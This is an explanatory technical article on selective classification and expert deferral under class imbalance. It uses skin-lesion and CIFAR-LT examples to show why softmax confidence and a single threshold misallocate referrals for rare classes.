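# Selective classification and deferral on long-tailed data: why rare classes make confidence unreliable

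## What abstention, deferral and long-tailed data are

In selective classification, a classifier labels only the inputs it is confident enough about and abstains on the rest, whereas an ordinary classifier labels every input. The remaining cases go to a person, a further test or another model. Chow and Hellman each published on the idea in 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). Most of the theory counts every mistake alike, which is reasonable when the classes are of similar size. It is less so when a few classes supply most of the training data, because the decision to abstain depends on the classifier's confidence, which then partly reflects how common a class is.

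In dermatology, for example, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, described in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. The photographs came from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, and they fall into seven diagnostic categories of very unequal size. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) removes repeat photographs of the same lesion and counts 5,403 melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), or 72.3% of the remaining images, and only 73 dermatofibromas, a benign growth.

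Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on this collection. For each new lesion, the classifier gives a diagnosis and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, the clinic refers the lesion to a dermatologist; otherwise it accepts the diagnosis. The clinic hopes that the referred lesions will be the ones the classifier would have got wrong. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes this kind of workflow.

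### The parts of a selective classifier

Here x denotes an input (an image) and y its true class. The classifier h maps x to a predicted class h(x). In a neural network, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's confidence is the largest of these numbers. The rejection rule r equals 1 when the system abstains and 0 when it accepts the case and returns h(x).

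Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, P(r(x) = 0). The error on accepted cases, often called selective risk, is P(h(x) ≠ y | r(x) = 0). If the clinic's system accepts 800 of 1,000 lesions and mislabels 40 of those, its coverage is 80% and its error on accepted cases is 5%. One can also compute coverage for a single class. If 50 of the 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the system accepts 45 of them, coverage for melanoma is 90%, compared with 80% overall.

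The usual rejection rule is a threshold on a score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a scoring function, where the pair abstains whenever the score falls below a chosen value. Softmax confidence is a popular score because any trained network already provides it. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error on accepted cases if low-scoring predictions are more likely to be wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots that error against coverage.

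Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, either because the classes overlap there or because the model has the wrong form. Novelty rejection covers inputs unlike anything in the training data. A rare class fits neither description neatly. A network trained on 73 examples of dermatofibroma has seen the class before, but it may have learned little about the boundary between dermatofibroma and neighbouring classes. Confidence thresholds are a form of ambiguity rejection, so they can help with rare classes only if the network's scores reflect this lack of knowledge.

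### Abstention, deferral and cascades

The literature uses "reject", "abstain" and "defer" loosely for three tasks, which differ in what happens to a case after the classifier passes it on.

In the simplest task, abstention with a fixed penalty, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, whatever the input. This formulation ignores what happens to the case after the system abstains. It suits a system that withholds an answer, or one with a backup so reliable that every referral carries the same penalty.

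Deferral to an expert drops the assumption of a dependable backup. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the classifier and the expert together as one system, whose error is

P(classifier wrong, case accepted) + P(expert wrong, case deferred).

The expert may know things that the classifier does not, such as a patient's history, but may also be less accurate than the classifier on some inputs. Replacing the expert's error with a constant c gives the fixed-cost task, so abstention is a special case of deferral. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* computes the accuracy of the combined team for dermatologists who are right between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on experience. If the classifier has a 70% chance of being right about a lesion, deferring to a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time raises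 the chance of a correct diagnosis, while deferring to one who is right 60% of the time lowers it. A good deferral rule therefore has to compare the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's, whereas an abstention rule uses only the classifier's.

A cascade puts a second model in the expert's place. The system runs a small model first and uses a deferral rule to decide when to call a larger one, aiming to keep most of the larger model's accuracy with less computation on average. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, minimise the combined error of the two models subject to a limit on the share of inputs that reach the second. They point out that this objective is a special case of Mozannar and Sontag's. In practice, though, a large model can label a whole training set overnight, whereas a specialist's opinions are scarce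 and expensive, which limits how much anyone can learn about where the specialist errs. Cascades commonly defer based on the small model's confidence alone, but *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) adds an estimate of the next model's confidence.

Abstention also has a ceiling that deferral and cascades lack. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, explains that a confidence score selects among existing answers, while deferral and cascades add a second predictor and so change the underlying accuracy. If a classifier is right on 700 of 1,000 cases, a second predictor could correct some of the 300 mistakes, but a rejection rule cannot correct any. Even a perfect rule that accepts 800 cases must accept 100 of the mistakes, so accuracy on accepted cases cannot exceed 700/800, or 87.5%.

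### Chow's rule

For abstention at a fixed cost, the best policy has been known since Chow's work. Predict the most probable class, and abstain when its probability is below 1 − c. The probability in question is the posterior probability, that is, the true probability of the class given the input. Write p(x) for the largest posterior probability at x. The justification takes two lines:

Answering with the most probable class has expected cost 1 − p(x); abstaining has cost c.

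Abstaining is cheaper exactly when c < 1 − p(x), which is the same as p(x) < 1 − c.

The total expected loss is the average of these losses over all inputs, and the choice at one input does not affect the loss at another. Choosing the option with the lower loss at every input therefore minimises the total. This holds only if every error adds the same fixed loss wherever it occurs, which is not true for some of the error measures defined below.

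If the loss for abstaining is c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. A lesion whose most likely diagnosis has probability 0.75 goes to the specialist, because answering has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the referral. Among seven diagnoses, the most likely one always has probability at least 1/7, so the rule never abstains if c is 6/7 or more. With two classes, it never abstains if c is 1/2 or more.

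The true posterior probabilities are unknown, so in practice one trains a network with the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards assigning high probability to the correct label, and uses the softmax confidence in place of p(x). This makes Chow's rule a plug-in rule. The rule is optimal with the true probabilities, but with estimated ones the quality of its decisions depends on the quality of the estimate.

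Few clinics could say what c is. They are more likely to know how many lesions their specialists can examine in a week, which sets a budget for abstentions. If the budget is a tenth of the inputs, the best rule abstains on the tenth with the lowest p(x). Any other rule with the same budget has to accept something from that tenth and abstain on something above it, which can only add expected error. The best rule is therefore a threshold t on p(x), and it coincides with Chow's rule at cost c = 1 − t. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) proves that every budget has a matching cost, provided the probabilities vary continuously over the inputs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses the same correspondence for two classes, finding the rule for a given budget by searching over costs.

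*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) extends the equivalence to a third formulation of the problem. The first formulation fixes a penalty for abstaining. The second sets a minimum coverage and minimises the error on accepted cases, and the third sets a maximum for that error and maximises coverage. All three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an input x when its expected loss is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. Only the value of the threshold differs. If many inputs lie exactly on the threshold, the rule accepts some of them at random to meet the target.

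Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe the usual way to set the threshold, which is to take a percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data. Suppose the clinic can refer a tenth of its lesions, and a tenth of the held-out lesions have confidence below 0.72. The threshold is then 0.72, which implies that a referral is 0.28 times as bad as a misdiagnosis. The clinic has made this judgement without discussing it, and has applied the same figure to moles and melanomas. Budgets of this size are realistic. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, for example, defers the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty.

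### Long-tailed data and the standard benchmarks

A dataset is imbalanced when its classes differ greatly in size. Long-tailed data are a special case. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) define them as having a very large number of classes that each have few examples but together are considerably important. By that definition HAM10000, with its seven categories, is imbalanced but hardly long-tailed, and a catalogue of species is a better example. Zhang and colleagues note that many authors now use the two terms interchangeably. Most of the reasoning about confidence applies to both kinds of data.

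The large classes form the head of the distribution and the small ones the tail. The boundary between them varies by study; Narasimhan and colleagues count a class as tail if it has 20 or fewer training images. The imbalance ratio, a common summary of the distribution, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. For HAM10000 without repeat images, it is 5,403/73, or about 74.

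The usual benchmarks are three image collections. Researchers made CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT by deleting images from well-known balanced or nearly balanced collections of photographs until a long tail appeared. The iNaturalist collection of plant and animal photographs is naturally long-tailed because people photograph some species far more often than others.

| Benchmark | Classes | Images in largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Share of images in tail classes (Narasimhan and colleagues) |
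|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, usual version | 100 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 3% |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 2% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | about 8,140 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 12% |

In CIFAR-100-LT, class sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next, from 500 training images down to 5. About 30 of the 100 classes have 20 images or fewer, and together they hold about 3% of the training set. A classifier could get every image in those classes wrong and lose only three percentage points of accuracy on test data with the same class proportions. The original test set contains every class in equal proportion, so the same failure there would lower accuracy by about 30 points. Narasimhan and colleagues reweight the test images to restore the long tail, so a plain accuracy figure means little without the class proportions of the test data.

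### Balanced error, worst-group error and calibration

Two other measures show failures on rare classes. Both use the error rate within each group of classes, where a group may be a single class or a larger set such as the head or the tail. Balanced error is the average of these rates, with every group counting equally however many examples it has. Worst-group error is the highest of these rates.

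Consider 1,000 lesions, of which 950 are nevi and 50 are melanomas. A classifier mislabels 5 of the nevi and 35 of the melanomas, so its accuracy is 96%. Its error rate is about 0.5% on nevi and 70% on melanomas, which gives a balanced error of roughly 35% and a worst-group error of 70%. A program that called every lesion a nevus would be 95% accurate, with a balanced error of 50%.

When classes are split into one head group and one tail group, as in the experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues, a species that the classifier always misses can have little effect on its group's error rate, because the group contains thousands of other species. Computing the error for each class would reveal the failure, but an error rate based on two or three test images is very noisy.

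When the system may abstain, both measures use only the accepted cases in each group. Suppose a rejection rule refers 20 of the 35 missed melanomas and none of the others. Of the 30 melanomas that remain, 15 are wrong, so the error rate for the class falls from 70% to 50%. Each error on an accepted melanoma now adds one thirtieth to the class's error rate instead of one fiftieth. The weight of an error therefore depends on the rejection rule, and the case-by-case argument for Chow's rule no longer holds.

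A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in nine out of ten cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from uncertainty estimation, which tries to measure the model's ignorance or the ambiguity of a case.

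How much calibration matters depends on how one sets the threshold. Under a referral budget, only the order of the scores matters. Two classifiers that make the same predictions and rank 1,000 lesions identically will refer the same 100, even if one gives a confidence of 0.99 where the other gives 0.8. Under a fixed penalty of 0.1 per referral, the threshold is 0.9, so the first classifier answers that case and the second refers it. Calibration is also an average over cases, so a classifier can be calibrated on the whole dataset and still be badly overconfident on the few cases from a rare class.

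## How class imbalance distorts a classifier's confidence

A network trained on long-tailed data can give misleading confidence for two reasons. Its outputs reflect the class proportions of the training set, and would even if the network had learned perfectly. The training set also has very few examples of the rare classes, so the network's estimates for them are poor. A simple correction to the scores removes the effect of the proportions but cannot make up for the lack of examples.

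### The class prior

Bayes' rule splits the posterior probability of a class into two factors:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

P(x | y) is how common inputs like x are within class y, and P(y) is the class prior. To compare a tail class with a head class, it is easier to work with ratios:

P(tail | x) / P(head | x) = [P(x | tail) / P(x | head)] × [P(tail) / P(head)].

The first bracket measures the evidence in the input. If inputs like x are 20 times as common among tail cases as among head cases, the evidence favours the tail class by 20 to 1.

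Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each label occurs among similar training inputs. Those frequencies depend on how many examples of each class the training set contains. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the softmax output as an estimate of P(y | x) under the training set's class proportions.

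Suppose a training set has 10,000 head cases and 100 tail cases, and a certain appearance occurs in 1% of the head cases and 20% of the tail cases. Its rate is 20 times higher in the tail class, but it occurs in 100 head cases and only 20 tail cases, so a perfect classifier gives the head class a confidence of 100/120, or 83%. Another appearance occurs in 0.1% of the head cases and 20% of the tail cases. Its rate is 200 times higher in the tail class, but because it occurs in 10 head cases and 20 tail cases, the classifier gives the tail class a confidence of only 67%.

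With a threshold of 80%, the system accepts the head label for every case with the 20-to-1 appearance, so it mislabels all 20 tail cases in that group. It defers on every case with the 200-to-1 appearance, although it would have labelled the 20 tail cases in that group correctly.

| Evidence for the tail class | Label and confidence, head class 100 times as common | Decision at 80% | Probability of the tail class if both classes were equally common |
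|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | head, 99% | accept | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | head, 83% | accept | 95% |
| 50 to 1 | head, 67% | defer | 98% |
| 200 to 1 | tail, 67% | defer | 99.5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | tail, 91% | accept | 99.9% |

The system accepts a head label even when the evidence favours the tail class by 25 to 1, but it accepts a tail label only when the evidence favours the tail class by at least 400 to 1. Its mistakes on tail cases therefore tend to be confident head labels. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) measures such mistakes with the False Head Rate, the share of tail cases that a classifier assigns to head classes. It treats these mistakes as generally riskier than other errors.

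### When these figures are calibrated

The 83% is correct if the classifier meets the same proportions in use as in training, because 100 of every 120 cases with the 20-to-1 appearance belong to the head class. Chow's rule is also right to accept these cases under its own objective. If each abstention counts as 0.2 of an error, deferring all 120 counts as 24 errors, whereas accepting them produces 20. For the 30 cases with the 200-to-1 appearance, answering produces 10 errors and deferring counts as only 6, so the rule defers. The probabilities are accurate, so if a clinic considers missing the rare disease worse than other errors, its disagreement is with an objective that weights all errors equally.

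The classifier's confidences stop being accurate when the class proportions change. On a test set with equally many cases of both classes, the head label for the 20-to-1 appearance is right about 5% of the time, but the classifier's confidence in it is still 83%. The tail label for the 200-to-1 appearance is right 99.5% of the time, but the confidence is 67%. The same classifier is now overconfident in its head labels and underconfident in its tail labels.

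Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution, and gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier when a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia more prevalent. If each disease still looks the same and only the class proportions differ, the change is called label shift. Bayes' rule corrects for it by multiplying each class's probability by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the head class becomes 10 times as common as the tail class instead of 100 times. The appearance that favors the tail class 20 to 1 then gives that class a probability of 20/30, or 67%, so the best label changes from head to tail.

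The new proportions are often unknown. Moreo describes a 2002 method by Saerens and colleagues that estimates them from unlabelled cases. It starts from the training proportions, corrects every case's probabilities, averages them to get a new estimate of the proportions, and repeats until the estimate settles. The classifier must already be calibrated for the training distribution, a condition that is hard to meet for rare classes.

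### Logit adjustment

The same correction can also serve a different goal. If every class should count equally, as in balanced error, the best label is the one with the highest P(x | y), whatever the class proportions. Since P(x | y) is proportional to P(y | x)/P(y), one can recover it by dividing each posterior probability by the class prior. On the scale of the network's scores before the softmax, called logits, division becomes subtraction. The method that Menon and colleagues call post-hoc logit adjustment therefore predicts the class with the highest value of

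f_y(x) − τ log π_y,

where f_y(x) is the logit for class y, π_y is the share of that class in the training set, and τ is a positive number.

For the appearance that is 20 times as common in the tail class, the classifier assigns the head class five times the tail class's probability, so the head logit is higher by log 5, or 1.6. With τ = 1, the adjustment lowers the head logit by log 100, or 4.6, relative to the tail logit. The tail class then leads by 3.0, which corresponds to the 20-to-1 odds given by the image evidence alone.

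In theory τ should be 1, but Menon and colleagues tune it because neural networks' outputs are often poorly calibrated. Choosing another value has the same effect on the predicted label as first applying temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite.

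The adjustment can also be built into training by adding τ log π_y to each logit inside the loss and leaving it out at prediction time, so that the network learns the balanced probabilities directly. This loss requires a larger gap in score when a rare class has to beat a common one than the other way round. Adjusting during training and adjusting afterwards give the same solution for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, but can give different ones for neural networks.

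A simpler-looking remedy is to weight each example's loss by the inverse of its class's share of the training data. Menon and colleagues point out that this has little effect once a network can separate the training classes, because a loss of zero stays zero under any weight.

Logit adjustment raises accuracy on balanced test sets. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) report 47.6% accuracy for ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, and 52.9% after adjusting the logits of the same kind of network by the class frequencies. At a ratio of 200, accuracy rises from 43.4% to 48.7%. They also give a version for any target class distribution, which subtracts the log of the training prior and adds the log of the target prior. A clinic that knows its own case mix can use that mix as the target instead of equal classes.

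The adjusted probability applies to the target population, which may differ from the population the system serves. After full adjustment, a case whose appearance is 20 times as likely in the tail class is assigned a 95% probability of belonging to that class. In a clinic with the original class proportions, only 17% of such cases do. The adjusted probability is useful for choosing a label when classes should count equally, but a doctor who reads it as the chance that the diagnosis is right will greatly overestimate that chance. Rejection rules built on reweighted probabilities have to distinguish choosing a label from estimating the chance that it is correct.

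### Learning from a handful of examples

So far we have assumed that the classifier's P(y | x) is exact. A real classifier has to estimate it from the training set, which in CIFAR-100-LT may contain only five images of a tail class.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why overfitting harms the smaller class more. It studies linear classifiers, which include the last layer of a neural network, when the number of input features is comparable to the number of training examples. It models the data as two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. With so many features, a linear boundary can often separate the training examples perfectly even though the clouds overlap.

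On new data, the classifier's scores for each class follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The training scores follow the same curve, except that the part on the wrong side is missing. The classifier has used its spare features to move the examples that would have fallen there to the correct side, where they pile up at the margin, the smallest distance between any training example and the boundary. This shift occurs only for the examples it was trained on.

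Training can push examples out to the margin, but the average squared push over all training examples is limited. The minority class makes up little of that average, so pushing its examples uses little of the limit. The boundary with the widest margin therefore relies heavily on pushing minority examples, and on new data it lies too close to the minority class. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15%, the classifier pushed more than half of the minority examples to the margin. As the minority share approaches zero, the error rate approaches 100% on the minority class and zero on the majority class.

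One can move the boundary back by demanding a wider margin for the minority class. Lyu and colleagues prove that this changes only the position of the boundary and leaves its direction as it was. At the best position both classes have the same error rate, which for large samples is

Φ(−ρ‖μ‖).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the centres of the clouds, and ρ measures how well the learned direction agrees with the ideal one, with 1 for perfect agreement. If ‖μ‖ is 1.75, the error rate is 4% at ρ = 1 and 15% at ρ = 0.6. Moving the boundary cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from a badly learned direction, and this part grows as the minority share shrinks. In further simulations, calibration also got worse as the imbalance grew, even with the boundary at its best position.

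Perfect separation of the training set also encourages overconfidence. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so training keeps raising the confidence. The network can then give a new tail case an extreme score based on a direction it learned from very little data.

With few examples, a network may also learn the wrong features. *OFBD* (2026) compares what networks trained on CIFAR-100-LT and networks trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 learn about image backgrounds. The difference was larger for tail classes than for head classes. Background pixels also had a growing and more erratic influence on training for tail classes. This is plausible because, if all five photographs of a species show it on snow, the training set contains no evidence that the snow is irrelevant. The network's confidence on a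 new photograph may then depend mostly on whether it shows snow.

### Larger weights for head classes

The logit for a class is the dot product of the class's weight vector and the image's features, w_y · Φ(x), where Φ(x) now stands for the features computed by the earlier layers. If an image matches two classes equally well, the class with the longer weight vector gets the larger logit. Earlier work found that head classes tend to have longer weight vectors, and proposed dividing each class's logit by the length of its vector.

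To test how general this pattern is, Menon and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two standard optimisers. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the length of a class's weight vector rose strongly with the class's frequency. With Adam, the length was unrelated to frequency or fell as frequency rose. Both optimisers reached a similar balanced error. Long weight vectors for head classes therefore depend on the optimiser, and dividing by their length does not help a network trained with Adam.

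Another weakness of dividing each score by a positive number is that it can never move a tail class with a score of −1 ahead of a head class with a score of 2, whereas subtracting log priors can.

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) reports that mixup lengthens the weight vectors of tail classes and shortens those of head classes. Mixup helped while the network was learning its features. Adding it when retraining the last layer brought no clear gain and sometimes did harm, so the study uses label smoothing there instead, which makes the training labels slightly less certain by an amount that depends on the class.

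### What logit adjustment leaves in place

Adjusting for the class prior does not make networks about equally accurate on head and tail classes of similar difficulty, so the prior is not the only problem. *BAPE* (2025) reports that logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 100, reaches 67.2% accuracy on the classes with the most training images, 51.9% on the middle group and 29.5% on the classes with the fewest. The test set is balanced, so its proportions do not explain the gap.

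The derivation of logit adjustment relies on assumptions that fail when data are scarce. One is that the unadjusted network matches the posterior probabilities of the training distribution, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. If the network overstates a tail class's probability because an image has snow in the background, subtracting a constant from that class's logit leaves the error in place.

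The constant may also be wrong. Bhat and colleagues average a trained network's predicted probabilities over the training set to find its effective prior. For a perfect model, this average would equal the class frequencies. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 200, the average was higher than the class frequencies for head classes and lower for the others, so the usual adjustment removes too little of the head bias. Using the effective prior instead raised accuracy from 48.7% to 49.6%. At a ratio of 10, the gain was only 0.1 points. These small gains suggest that most of the remaining error has other causes.

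The distortion probably lies in the features. Zhang and colleagues observe that deep networks become biased towards the large classes while learning to extract features, whereas in older systems with hand-designed features, the imbalance affected only the classification stage. If the features do not distinguish two rare classes, changing the final scores will not separate them.

### Measured calibration on long-tailed data

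Most studies summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. An ECE of 20% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports ECE for a ResNet-32 trained with ordinary cross-entropy. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports it for larger networks, including the ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 in the table.

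| Network | Dataset | ECE at ratio 10 | ECE at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10-LT | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100-LT | 22.9% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100-LT | 19.5% | 48.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-LT | 24.1% | 52.5% |

On the full, balanced CIFAR-100, the ECE was 8.6% for the ResNet-50 and 10.8% for the ViT-B/16. Imbalance is therefore associated with a large increase in ECE, and in every row the ECE is much higher at an imbalance ratio of 100 than at 10.

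ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the direction can be inferred here from the model's accuracy. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the ResNet-32 classified 38.3% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly and had an ECE of 38.2%. It was therefore almost certainly overconfident across nearly the whole range, with an average confidence of about 77%.

These figures mix the two causes. The CIFAR evaluation images stay balanced (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Enhanced Long-Tailed Recognition with Contrastive CutMix Augmentation*), so even a perfect model of the training distribution would have a high ECE. In a clinic whose case mix matches its training data, the error from the mismatch between training and evaluation data would disappear, but the error from scarce examples would remain. The published totals do not show how large each part is.

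The way a network is trained can make it underconfident instead of overconfident. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) studies cervical cell images in four classes of very different size. Its networks were underconfident, with a best temperature below 1, so their probabilities needed to be more extreme. The study relates this to its training procedure, which sampled small classes more often and so flattened the class prior. A flattened prior does lower confidence in common classes. If the evidence favours a head class by 5 to 1, a network trained on equal proportions gives it a probability of 83%, but if that class is 100 times as common, the correct probability is 99.8%. However, the result comes from only 962 images, and accuracy was close to the maximum. A network that is almost always right has little room for overconfidence, so the sampling may not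 be the whole explanation.

With ordinary cross-entropy training, it is harder to predict whether a classifier will be overconfident or underconfident when it assigns a tail label. The class prior makes it underconfident on a balanced test set, because it assigns a tail label only when the evidence is very strong. Overfitting has the opposite effect and can make it highly confident in a tail label for a poor reason. Which effect is larger probably depends on the dataset and the network.

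Changes to training can lower the overall calibration error considerably. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, ordinary mixup reduced the ResNet-32's ECE on CIFAR-100-LT from 38.2% to 32.7% at an imbalance ratio of 100. The paper's own method, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that lie between two classes, with labels to match, reduced ECE to 16.0% and raised accuracy from 38.3% to 48.9%. The method's ECE still more than doubled between ratios of 10 and 100.

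### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling is the standard way to calibrate a network after training, but it did little in the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues. At a ratio of 100, it reduced the ResNet-50's ECE from 48.6% to 44.3% and the ViT-B/16's from 52.5% to 49.2%.

The class prior shifts the logits of different classes by different amounts, whereas a temperature divides them all by the same number. In the two-class example, the classifier gives the head label 83% confidence for the 20-to-1 appearance, but on balanced data that label is right 5% of the time. Raising the temperature can lower the confidence towards 50% but never below it. With 100 classes the confidence can fall much further, so this limit cannot fully account for the poor results. The data used to fit the temperature probably matter too. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their long-tailed calibration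 set as highly skewed, and a temperature fitted to mostly head cases will suit those cases.

Their own method sets the temperature by how a prediction's confidence ranks against the calibration set, with lower-ranked predictions getting a higher temperature. It fits only two numbers, and it reduced the ResNet-50's ECE to 5.1% and the ViT-B/16's to 8.4%. They also found that the largest gaps on long-tailed data occur at medium confidence, which they attribute to classes of medium frequency.

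Such a low ECE can hide miscalibration in individual classes, because it covers all classes together and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a clinic's classifier labels 900 lesions as nevi and 100 as melanomas, all with 80% confidence. If 738 of the nevus labels (82%) and 62 of the melanoma labels (62%) are correct, overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, yet the melanoma labels are overconfident by 18 points. A single temperature that lowered confidence in the melanoma labels would also lower it in the nevus labels, which are already underconfident by 2 points.

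*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) provides direct evidence of this kind of cancellation in a related setting. It examines methods that return a set of candidate labels meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate, and finds that the standard version exceeds that rate for head classes and falls short of it for tail classes.

One approach is to give each class its own temperature. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) does this by grouping validation cases by predicted class and choosing the temperature at which each group's average confidence equals its accuracy. In the clinic, this would lower the confidence of melanoma labels to about 62% and raise that of nevus labels to 82%. However, the temperature is hardest to estimate for the classes that most need their own, because they have little validation data. If the validation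 set contains only ten predictions of a class and the true accuracy is 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

When a clinic has a referral budget, only the order of the scores determines which cases it refers. In a two-class problem, a single temperature doesn't change that order, but separate temperatures and logit adjustment can.

### Large pretrained models

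A network pretrained on a very large dataset has already learned general features, so it should need fewer examples of each rare class. Pretraining should therefore help with the second cause of distorted confidence, but it does not remove the first. Training the final layer with cross-entropy on data in which one class is 100 times as common as another still builds that ratio into the posterior, however good the features are.

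Evidence suggests that scarce examples remain a problem too. Lyu and colleagues froze two pretrained networks, a ResNet-18 for images and the language model BERT for film reviews, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The minority class made up 10% of the 555 images and 2% of the 6,377 reviews. Both experiments produced training scores with the same truncated pattern as in the simulations, and the effect was worse for the minority class. These experiments covered scores and accuracy, while the calibration results in the same work come from simulated data.

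*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes images of a class have the same distribution in training and in use. Adapting the whole network can break this assumption for tail classes. With very few training images, the network can learn features that fit those images closely, while the features of new images from the class remain widely scattered. Logit adjustment then starts from the wrong P(x | y), and knowing the class proportions exactly does not help.

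A larger architecture does not prevent miscalibration either. Chakraborty and colleagues measured a higher uncorrected ECE for the ViT-B/16 than for the ResNet-50 at both imbalance ratios and on the balanced data.

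## Why one confidence threshold sends the wrong cases to the expert

On long-tailed data, deferring cases below a confidence threshold can use up the expert's time without correcting any of the classifier's mistakes on the rare class. This can happen even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals the chance that its label is right.

### An example with exact probabilities

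Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a common disease (the head class) and 50 have a rare one (the tail class). Their images fall into three regions. All the images within a region look alike, so no classifier can separate the two diseases there. The best possible classifier learns the proportion of each disease in a region and predicts the more frequent one.

| Region | Head cases | Tail cases | Label | Confidence | Errors |
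|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 10 | head | 98.9% | 10 tail cases |
| B | 50 | 20 | head | 71.4% | 20 tail cases |
| C | 10 | 20 | tail | 66.7% | 10 head cases |

The confidence in each region equals the share of correct labels there, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. It makes 40 errors, an overall error rate of 4%. Thirty of them fall on the 50 tail cases, a tail error rate of 60%.

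A specialist has time for 30 cases. A threshold of 70% defers exactly the 30 cases in region C. The table compares this with deferring 30 random cases from region B, assuming that the specialist is always right.

| | No deferral | Defer region C | Defer 30 cases from B (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the specialist repairs | none | 10 head | 8.6 tail |
| Error on accepted cases | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
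| Tail error on accepted cases | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Tail cases with a wrong final diagnosis | 30 | 30 | 21.4 |

Deferring region C lowers the error on accepted cases, which is the clinic's main measure. But region C contains all 20 tail cases that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier gave the other 30 a head label, so every accepted tail case is wrong. The specialist corrects ten head cases and confirms the 20 correct tail labels. Of the 50 patients with the rare disease, 30 still get the wrong diagnosis, the same number as without deferral.

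Cases in region C go to the expert first because of the class prior. The region contains 20 of the 50 tail cases and 10 of the 950 head cases, so its appearance is 38 times as common in the tail class as in the head class. But the head class is 19 times as large, which reduces the odds for the tail class to 2 to 1. In region A, the appearance is less than 5 times as common in the head class as in the tail class, and the prior raises the odds for the head class to 89 to 1.

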